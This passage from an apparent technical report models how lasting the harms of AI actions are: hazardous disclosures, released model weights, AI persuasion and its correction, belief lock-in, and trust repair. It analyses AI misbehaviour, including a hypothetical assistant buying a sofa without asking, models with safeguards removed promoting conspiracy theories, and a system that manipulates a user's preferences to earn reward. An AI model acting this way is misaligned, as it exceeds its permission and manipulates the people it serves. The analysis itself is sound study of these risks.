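Such a model needs three parts: what is already public, what the disclosure adds, and what else a reader needs, such as skill, materials and money. The effect of the disclosure is the ability that readers gain, or gain earlier, compared with a baseline in which nobody made it. For a date t, that is

effect(t) = Σ [P(reader can do it by t, with the disclosure) − P(reader can do it by t, without it)]

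where the sum runs over all potential readers.

Suppose 1,000 people read the post about the lock, and 50 of them have the tools and patience to use it. Ten of those 50 would have found the method elsewhere within a year, so after a year the post has enabled 40 more people to open the lock. If a popular video already explained the method and 40 of the 50 would have seen it, the post would enable only ten more. If the method needs a tool that none of the readers can get, the post doesn't enable anyone to open the lock for now.

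That can change if the tool becomes cheap. Bostrom described a similar trend in biology, where the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens were already public and machines for making DNA were getting better and easier to obtain. The effect of a disclosure can therefore grow for years, even if nobody publishes anything more.

The effect can also shrink. Suppose a locksmith's website would have published the same method six months later and reached the same readers. The post then lets 40 people open the lock six months early, but makes no difference to who can open it after that. Even if the readers never forget the method, they would have learned it from the website anyway. Any burglaries they commit in those six months remain part of the effect.

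A variable that records only whether information is public would miss part of the hazard. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable reader to do harm. He also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone points out an especially dangerous possibility that is already in print. A person who wants to do harm has a huge number of options to search through. An assistant that reads a hundred public papers and lists the three most dangerous does that search for them, even though it discloses no new facts. The model should therefore include how likely a reader is to find a method and recognise its importance.

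A lawsuit to suppress a hazardous idea can help confirm it. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing a writer's conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on technology, the government failed to prevent publication, and the case drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the conjectures.

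### Skills that nobody has written down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that people may lose the ability to use a published text, even though copies of it are easy to make and hard to remove. In a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't say exactly how they do it. Documents alone can't pass on tacit knowledge, so if weapons designers retire without training successors, that knowledge is lost when they die, and anyone building the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

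The history of the first atomic bomb supports the claim that tacit knowledge matters. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the design's theoretical problems. Within three years, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy in 1945 and set out to copy it. This took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory. The British still needed five years and ended up with a different design.

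These delays had other causes too. The Soviet Union had to build an atomic industry in a country devastated by war, and Britain had fewer resources than America for producing the bomb's nuclear material. A better comparison is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose cleared staff could read the documents from Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in 1953, both failed, but Livermore was deliberately trying something new instead of copying. The first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie accepts as evidence against a strong version of the argument.

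This shows that the skill is slow to acquire, but there is less evidence that a country can lose it. The closest case is a voluntary three-year pause in American testing that began in 1958. Designers who remembered it told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the laboratories had come to trust their computer programs more, especially as some senior staff left. A later test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. However, the designers had a reason to stress the value of experience, because the laboratories were resisting a permanent test ban.

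MacKenzie gives three reasons not to overstate the case. Everyone now knows that the weapons are possible, which would encourage and focus a new attempt. Related skills survive in other industries, including nuclear power. And a group that wanted only a crude weapon might not need to do most of the work that national programmes did. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

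Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably delays a weapons programme and makes it more expensive, but doesn't stop it. He points out that manufacturers can build a skill into equipment. The standard method for copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine for it. A reader of a published method may therefore be able to buy equipment instead of practising for years.

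A world model can therefore treat missing skill as a source of delay, but it shouldn't treat the loss of a skill as a way to reverse a disclosure. Losing a skill would take a generation and would require everyone who has it to stop teaching it, which an AI system can't arrange after posting a method. The loss would also be hard to reverse. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to undo.

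### A laboratory trial with novices

An AI system might shorten the delay by answering a novice's questions as they come up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

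The trial fits the definition of effect given above. Both groups had the same laboratory, materials and access to public information, so the difference between their results measures what the models added.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did. Chance could easily explain this difference, but with so few successes, the trial can't show that AI has no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect of AI could be anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

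Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells, a basic laboratory skill (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

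The participants' experience fits the idea that some skills are hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped less than they had first believed, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

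The trial left out some obstacles that a real attempt would involve, since the researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It also left out some possible advantages, since someone with more training might get more out of the models, and newer models might help novices more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. A verifier that has to limit the risk should use the upper end of the range, 2.62, instead of the middle estimate, and even that figure applies only to the models and tasks in the trial.

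### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and a dispute began over how much the journals should print.

In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general findings without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. The government would try to pass the details privately to people with a legitimate need for them. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, but the pause lasted a year.

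At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the attendees, mostly flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies could use the details to recognise dangerous strains in birds. They also said that nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to selected scientists.

The advisory board reconsidered in March, after the researchers had revised their papers, and now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained that the meeting's agenda and speakers had favoured that outcome. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent the paper abroad, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science*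 published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

The limits the board first proposed could not have kept the idea secret, because Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011 and newspapers had reported by December that such a virus was possible. Leaving out the methods could only have hindered people who had the laboratory and the skill to use them but could not have worked them out themselves. People therefore had a strong reason to accept limits if they feared there were even a few such people, and little reason if they thought there were almost none.

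The two sides also disagreed about the benefits, which the formula above omits because it counts only the ability to do harm. The details that might help an attacker might also help a health agency notice an outbreak early, so a specification that limits only harmful ability would forbid some papers that protect people on balance. Bostrom accepts that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

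No known attack has drawn on either paper. This is only weak evidence that publication was right, because the critics feared a small chance of enormous harm, and the papers will remain available to anyone who acquires the means to use them.

### The unilateralist's curse

During the dispute, many people had access to the unpublished details, including the researchers, editors and board members. Any of them could have released this information, so keeping the details secret required everyone to cooperate.

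Suppose ten people hold a hazardous file. All of them want what is best for everyone, and publishing the file would do more harm than good. Each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should be public. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With fifty people, the chance is about 92 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) names the problem and shows that when well-meaning agents each decide on their own judgement whether to take an action, someone will take it more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. Similarly, the person who publishes a hazardous file is likely to be the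 one who most underestimates its harm.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should defer to the group to some extent. If the ten holders vote and publish only with a majority, a harmful file is published only if at least six of them make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about three in a million. Requiring unanimity would be even safer for a harmful file, but if each holder has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks a useful file that ought to be public.

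History doesn't clearly favour deferring to others. The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The arithmetic behind the curse assumes that publishing is harmful, but in practice the people who hold the knowledge are trying to find out whether it is.

It also assumes that the holders make mistakes independently. Ten copies of one AI model that receive the same file will probably make similar mistakes. In the extreme case, all ten reach the same conclusion, and the chance that at least one publishes falls to 5 per cent. But the chance that a vote among them goes wrong rises from three in a million to 5 per cent. A rule that requires several AI agents to agree before publishing something protects against independent mistakes, so the agents should differ in ways that make them less likely to share mistakes, or a person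 should have one of the votes.

### Released model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a company releases them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the company's involvement. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can later add a filter or withdraw the model. After releasing the weights, it can't do either for copies that other people hold, and those people can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

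In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to them on a public forum, and copies spread. The unilateralist's curse would lead one to expect such a leak when a restricted release has many recipients.

Releasing a model's weights can add more ability than publishing a document because people can ask the model to explain a step again or suggest why an attempt failed. Readers of a paper have to find the skill they need elsewhere. The trial with novices gives some idea of how much this helped in 2025, since its participants also used models without the usual filters. The effect of releasing the weights is again the difference from the baseline, which includes every comparable model that people can already download.

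If another developer will soon release an equally capable model, withholding the weights only delays access to that capability until then. One way to estimate the delay is to measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated this lag at about a year. In October 2025, it estimated an average of about three months, using an index that combines many tests. The change of method may explain some of the difference.

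Open models' average lag in general ability is only a rough guide to how long a particular hazard is delayed, because they might catch up quickly in programming and slowly in laboratory work, or the reverse. Even a three-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair software before attackers can easily find its flaws, but it achieves much less if nobody prepares.

Measuring each release against what others will do anyway can also leave a large harm uncounted. Suppose five companies hold equally dangerous models, and each expects the others to release theirs within a week. Each company can correctly say that its release gives the public the dangerous ability at most a week early. Yet if all five held back, most people might not get that ability for years.

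The same problem arises with copies of one AI system. If ten copies of an assistant post the same dangerous method in the same hour, each adds almost nothing to what the other nine have disclosed. A verifier that checks each copy separately, taking the others' behaviour as given, could therefore approve all ten posts. To detect the harm, it has to compare the outcome with one in which no copy posts the method.

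## How lasting changes of belief arise from persuasion

Persuasion is sometimes reversible, unlike teaching someone how to open a lock. A person whom an assistant talks into an opinion may later drop it after forgetting the argument, hearing the other side or meeting a friend who disagrees. Whether this happens depends on the listener as well as on the message.

### A message and its correction

Bayes' rule describes how a perfect reasoner changes a belief. Suppose the father in the household example thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his plumber overcharges, which is odds of 1 to 4. The assistant then tells him something that he thinks he would be six times as likely to hear if the plumber overcharges as if he doesn't. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio, and the rule multiplies the odds by it:

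odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 6 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60 per cent. If the assistant later sends an equally strong correction, with a likelihood ratio of 1/6, the odds return to 1 to 4 and the belief to 20 per cent.

The father might instead give the correction only half the weight he gave the first message. Because evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, half the weight means dividing the odds by the square root of 6, about 2.45, instead of by 6. The odds then fall to 0.61, which is a probability of 38 per cent. A log of the assistant's messages would be the same in both cases, but in the second case nearly half of the change in his belief remains.

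Repeating the correction may help. If the father gives the second correction the same weight as the first, he returns to 20 per cent. But if each repetition counts half as much as the one before, the second leaves him at 28 per cent, and no number of repetitions will bring him back to 20.

The assistant could also admit that it made the story up. A perfect reasoner would then return to 20 per cent, however convincing the story had been. He might go even lower if he took the invention as a sign that there was no real evidence to find.

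### Beliefs that survive a correction

People often keep using information after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment. Some people read a report that blames a warehouse fire on carelessly stored flammable liquids, and only some of them later read a correction saying that the liquids were not the cause. Others read a report that never mentions the liquids. Researchers ask everyone questions such as what could have caused the explosions during the fire. People who read the correction usually rely on the liquids in their answers less than those who were not corrected, but often still more than those who never read about the liquids.

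According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, false information can go on affecting people's reasoning even when they demonstrably remember the correction, so forgetting doesn't explain why the effect persists. A world model that records only whether someone has received and remembered a correction would therefore sometimes count a belief as restored when it isn't.

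In the meta-analysis *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) pooled 65 results and found that corrections had a moderate influence on belief, with a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no effect. The figure was 0.48 for misinformation that researchers had made up for an experiment, but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Corrections also worked less well in politics (0.15) than in health (0.27).

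Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 people to measure how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected. The average remaining effect was a correlation of only 0.05, barely distinguishable from chance. The effect could be larger in real life if most of those studies used invented stories like the warehouse fire.

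Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well if people heard the misinformation from a credible source, if they heard it several times, or if the correction came after a delay. All three conditions hold if the father relies on an assistant that repeats the same mistake over several evenings before anyone notices. But corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, so the assistant may be the best one to send them.

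A correction that works as well as usual can also leave a belief changed if the original message had a larger effect. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* compared positive and negative false messages. Corrections reduced the impact of both equally, but the negative messages had changed attitudes more to begin with, so only their effect persisted.

Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work. In December 2025, Chan and Albarracin answered a critique of their meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science (*Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*).

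In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recover from persuasion by an AI model. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants then learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

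On average, the correction more than reversed the effect of the first conversation. But it came immediately, from the same kind of source, and addressed each false claim individually. Few people who are misled outside a laboratory get a correction like that. Some participants may also have stayed convinced despite the average result. The first conversation had also raised belief in conspiracy theories that it didn't discuss, and rebutting specific claims may not undo that.

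### How long AI persuasion lasts

The effects of persuasion can fade without any correction, but early evidence suggested that the effects of talking to an AI model might not fade much. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) followed up with participants two months after the conversation.

Later results are less clear. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events. One to two months later, the researchers asked about different conspiracy theories. Belief in these was lower in some analyses but not in others.

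*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about political issues. When the researchers contacted participants in one of these experiments again after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

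*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The conversations were about ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. In a separate experiment, people were asked to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI model about something neutral, and followed up with the participants months later.

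| Persuader and outcome | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI, policy attitudes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Humans, policy attitudes | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| AI, donations | 21.3p of the £1 | none detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Fundraisers, donations | 6.6p of the £1 | none detectable after about 4.5 months |

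A large initial effect on attitudes does not necessarily last. The AI models changed attitudes nearly twice as much as the human persuaders at first, but about 85 per cent of the AI models' effect had gone by the follow-up. The researchers had registered their plans in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining AI effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the lasting effect is probably real but may be very small.

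A measurement after one month doesn't predict the effect after ten. If a change in attitude faded at a constant rate and 40 per cent of it was left after a month, only about 0.01 per cent would be left after ten months (0.4^10). The later study found about 14 per cent. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a change disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

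An average lasting change of 1.9 points could mean that everyone's opinion shifted by about two points, or that one person in twenty kept a change of 38 points and everyone else returned to their original opinion. A specification that limits the average would treat these outcomes as equal, although only the second includes people with a large and lasting change.

People can also act on a belief before it fades. After four and a half months, the donors in the last experiment were no more willing than the control group to give again, but the charity kept their money. Someone whose opinion changes for a week may vote that week, and the father cancelled his plumber's contract soon after the assistant convinced him. A world model needs to include such decisions as well as the beliefs behind them, because the decisions stay in force after the beliefs fade.

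Repeated conversations could sustain a change of belief that would otherwise fade. Suppose an assistant talks to someone every month, each conversation moves his opinion by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated change survives until the next one. After several months, his opinion will stay between about 7 and 17 points from where it began for as long as the conversations continue. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect. Their participants talked to the persuader for minutes, whereas people may use the same assistant for years.

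### Groups that don't drift back

A belief that would fade in one person can last in a group whose members confirm it to each other. Suppose each of eleven friends counts how many of the others believe a rumour, adds the strength of any campaign for it, and believes the rumour if the total is more than 5.

At first nobody believes the rumour. A campaign of strength 6 convinces all eleven people, so each now has ten friends who believe it. When the campaign ends, the total for each is still 10, so they all go on believing. An opposing campaign would need a strength of at least 5 to change their minds. Someone without these friends would have stopped believing as soon as the first campaign ended.

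This is an example of hysteresis, where the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, found it in a more elaborate computer model of political polarisation. The simulated people move towards the views of neighbours they resemble and away from those they disagree with, and how strongly depends on their tolerance of disagreement and their identification with a party. The researchers lowered tolerance and strengthened party identity, then turned both settings back. According to Rensselaer's *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization*, an account from the university where some of them work, this reversed the trend towards polarisation in some cases, but in others no recovery was possible.

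Macy and colleagues wanted to explain why the COVID-19 pandemic had not united Americans. In their model, a common threat can bring people together, but not once polarisation passes a critical level. *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* gives more reason to hope that outside shocks can reduce polarisation. In its model, most people would be better off if everyone became less polarised, but nobody gains by going first because the benefit comes only once enough people have changed. A national crisis might get them to change together. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) also presents a model in which society can cross into a divided state that is hard to leave.

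All three results come from models in which the researchers chose how people influence each other. They show that ordinary social pressure could make a change of opinion permanent, but not that it has done so in any real country. That would be hard to test directly, because nobody can restore a country's earlier conditions while keeping everything else the same.

If groups do behave in this way, studies of individuals can't settle whether persuasion is reversible. Participants in online experiments are mostly strangers to one another who go back to friends that nobody has tried to persuade. An assistant that talks to everyone in a town could change each person's beliefs as much in the first hour as an experiment does, but the change could last much longer across the town.

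### People and AI models that learn from each other

An AI model could reinforce people's beliefs as friends do. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, and people then adopt some of what the models tell them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will lead populations to settle on false beliefs and hold them with growing confidence.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and a number of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each person keeps making new, slightly inaccurate measurements. At every step, the AI system combines what the people believe, and each person combines their own measurements with what the AI system reports. Each person mistakenly treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinion. They therefore count the same evidence twice, pass the result back to the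 AI system and later count it again.

Let N be the number of participants including the AI system, λ₁ the weight the AI system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI system's. A weight of 1 means that the listener trusts the other's belief as much as their own. When confidence travels from the people to the AI system and back, the loop multiplies it by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

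The group eventually finds the true value if this number is 1 or less, and settles on a false one if it is more than 1.

With 100 people and weights of 0.1, the number is exactly 1. If both weights rise to 0.12, it becomes 1.44, and ten trips round the loop multiply the original confidence by about 38. New measurements add only a fixed amount of information at each step, so they soon have almost no effect by comparison, and any errors in the early measurements become permanent. With weights of 0.08, the number is 0.64, and only about 1 per cent of the original confidence remains after ten trips.

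The result depends heavily on how the AI system combines opinions. If it gives each of 100 people a weight of 0.1, it treats their agreement as ten times as informative as the opinion of one fully trusted person. If it averaged their opinions instead, giving each a weight of 0.01, the number would equal λ₂, and the group would settle on a false belief only if people trusted the AI system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that weights may fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and abilities that models don't learn from people could work against the loop.

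The researchers also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small AI model, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. Over 200 rounds, opinions on every topic converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

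The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations on a website that gives access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety declined over time among users of GPT-4 but increased among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also looked for changes at three dates when the site switched to a new model version, and on their main measure the trend turned downwards each time. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis gave results in the same direction, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

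Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of topics also doesn't by itself show that people share a false belief, since they may ask an assistant about fewer things without changing their minds about any of them. The mathematics and the simulation show how beliefs could lock in, but researchers have observed only a drop in variety, and locked-in beliefs are just one possible explanation for it.

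### Whose standpoint counts

So far, reversal has meant returning someone to the belief they held before. But the father now thinks he used to be naive about his plumber, and he would not want his old opinion back. An assistant that restored it would have to talk him out of something he considers true, and it might need the same methods that changed his mind.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically. They use a reward function that changes with the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state of mind.

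In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Before he believes in them, he never wants to see them and scores the first one at −100. Once he believes in them, he always wants more and scores each at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is greater than zero. A system that uses only his final opinion has reason to convert him even if it plans only one step ahead.

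Always using Bob's first opinion seems safer, but it works only if he starts out sceptical. It resembles a rule that the system must preserve or restore people's beliefs. If Bob already believes the theories when he first interacts with the system, the rule requires the system to keep him believing them, and to convert him again if he starts to doubt. Such a rule protects whatever someone believed when the designer measured it, so it would also protect the father's belief that his plumber was a thief if he had held it for twenty years.

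Another option is to compare Bob with how he would have changed if the system had done nothing. This baseline allows him to change his mind on his own. But it rules out the system helping him think better than he would have alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each one either risks influence that people would not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

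Their own best answer is to allow influence only when every standpoint accepts it. For each state of mind θ that the person could reach, the system's policy must score at least as well as doing nothing:

expected score(policy; θ) ≥ expected score(doing nothing; θ)

This is the strongest reply to the problem of standpoint, because nobody has to decide which version of Bob is the real one. But in Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The rule also gives Bob a veto in every state of mind that the system could bring about, including those that only manipulation could produce. A more persuasive system can bring about more states of mind in which Bob could object, so it may be allowed to do less.

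The rule is more useful when a person has the same goal from each standpoint. Whatever the father thinks of his plumber, he presumably wants to pay a fair price. The assistant may compare the bills with published rates, even though this could change his opinion, if he would welcome the comparison both before and after seeing the result. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose preferences count, and they hope AI systems can learn to do the same.

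### Changes of mind for good reasons

The comparison of bills suggests that we can also avoid choosing between old and new beliefs by looking at how the change came about. If the plumber does overcharge and the assistant shows the father good evidence of it, it seems wrong to count the father's new belief as damage. A specification that did so would forbid teaching and make an assistant withhold the truth from anyone who was mistaken.

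Accuracy isn't enough to make evidence good. Suppose the assistant shows the father three genuine quotes from other plumbers, all cheaper than his plumber's quote. If his plumber overcharges, 80 per cent of other plumbers would be cheaper, and if his plumber charges a fair price, 50 per cent would be. If the assistant picked the three quotes at random, the likelihood ratio is 0.8³/0.5³, or about 4.1, and the father should raise his probability that his plumber overcharges from 20 to 51 per cent.

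But suppose the assistant collected twelve quotes and showed him only three that were cheaper. Even if his plumber is fair, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least three of the twelve would be cheaper. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.02, so his estimate should stay at about 20 per cent. Each quote is as true as before, and only the way the assistant chose them has changed.

In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model then raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, but still reduced belief by about as much as before, at 11.0 points. The drop was partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was meant to promote. The instruction therefore favoured the truth, but the model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their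 context. Such a message would also be harder to correct afterwards, since it may contain no false claim to retract.

Listeners can't be relied on to notice when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that persuaders who made more factual claims in a conversation changed more minds, and that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied. A person who says the evidence convinced them may be describing their experience correctly and still have been misled.

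A better test is whether someone would keep the new belief, with the same confidence, after learning how the system chose what to tell him. The father would keep it if the three quotes were a random sample, and would mostly give it up if he learned about the other nine. This test doesn't require anyone to prefer his old opinion. Correcting a mistake needn't be manipulation under this test, because the assistant can reveal the missing quotes and let him draw his own conclusion, even if he doesn't return to 20 per cent.

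The test is hard to apply where people disagree about what counts as a good reason. On many of the policy questions in these experiments, well-informed people weigh the same facts differently and would still disagree after full disclosure. A verifier would also need a record of the information the system left out and a prediction of how the listener would respond to it.

A specification can permit changes that pass the test, but the world model should still include them. If the father has good reason to dismiss his plumber, the plumber still loses a customer. And if one assistant gives a million people the same apparently sound argument, any undiscovered error in it spreads to all of them at once.

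## Loss of trust and its repair

An assistant's behaviour also changes what people believe about the assistant. After the assistant in the household example bought a sofa without asking, the mother began to check every purchase herself. Trust is an observer's expectation of how another person or system will act, and it guides whether she relies on them. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) uses a definition that also includes a willingness to accept vulnerability. Two people with the same expectation may act differently if one has more to lose.

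The purchase of the sofa is a stable fact, so with perfect recall the mother will always know about it. But her trust is an expectation about what the assistant will do next, so new evidence can restore it even though she still remembers the purchase.

### Counting good and bad acts

A simple model of trust keeps two counts. Let α be one more than the number of good acts an observer has seen, and β one more than the number of bad acts. Then

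trust = α / (α + β)

Before the observer has seen anything, trust is 1/2. After 18 good acts it is 19/20, or 0.95. One betrayal lowers it to 19/21, or about 0.905, and 19 further good acts bring it back to 0.95. People may give a betrayal more weight than a good act, and the model can represent this by adding more than one to β for each betrayal.

| | Betrayal counts as one bad act | Betrayal counts as ten |
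|---|---|---|
| Trust before the betrayal | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trust afterwards | 0.905 | 0.63 |
| Good acts that restore 0.95 | 19 | 190 |
| Time this takes at two purchases a week | about ten weeks | almost two years |

In general, returning to trust level T takes T/(1 − T) good acts for each unit of the betrayal's weight. That is 19 good acts at a trust level of 0.95 and 199 at 0.995, even though a single bad act lowers trust only from 0.995 to 0.990. Hardly anyone would treat an assistant differently because of that drop. A specification should therefore set the recovery target at a level of trust at which people rely on the assistant, rather than at the exact earlier figure.

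In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) fitted a version of this model with separate weights for success and failure. Their data came from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that flagged possible threats. The model used each person's trust ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

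For most participants, a failure changed trust more than a success did. But four people reported almost no trust whatever the drones did, and some others' trust rose and fell in ways the model didn't predict. A world model that weighted failures and successes the same way for everyone would be wrong about these people.

The weights also determine where trust settles if an agent keeps making mistakes. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time ends up with a trust of 0.9 if successes and failures count equally. If each failure counts ten times as much as a success, trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 0.47.

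### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that distrust is central to public conflicts over risk. He found that negative events at nuclear facilities affected people's self-reported trust much more than positive events did. He attributed this to an asymmetry principle, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His participants were college students, according to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013).

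Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events had more effect than positive ones. However, British opinion already leaned against such food, so bad news might have had more effect only because it agreed with what people thought. Participants with clear views, for or against, did interpret events to fit them, but among those with intermediate views, negative events still had more effect. Two earlier surveys, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), also found evidence that both the kind of news and people's initial trust mattered.

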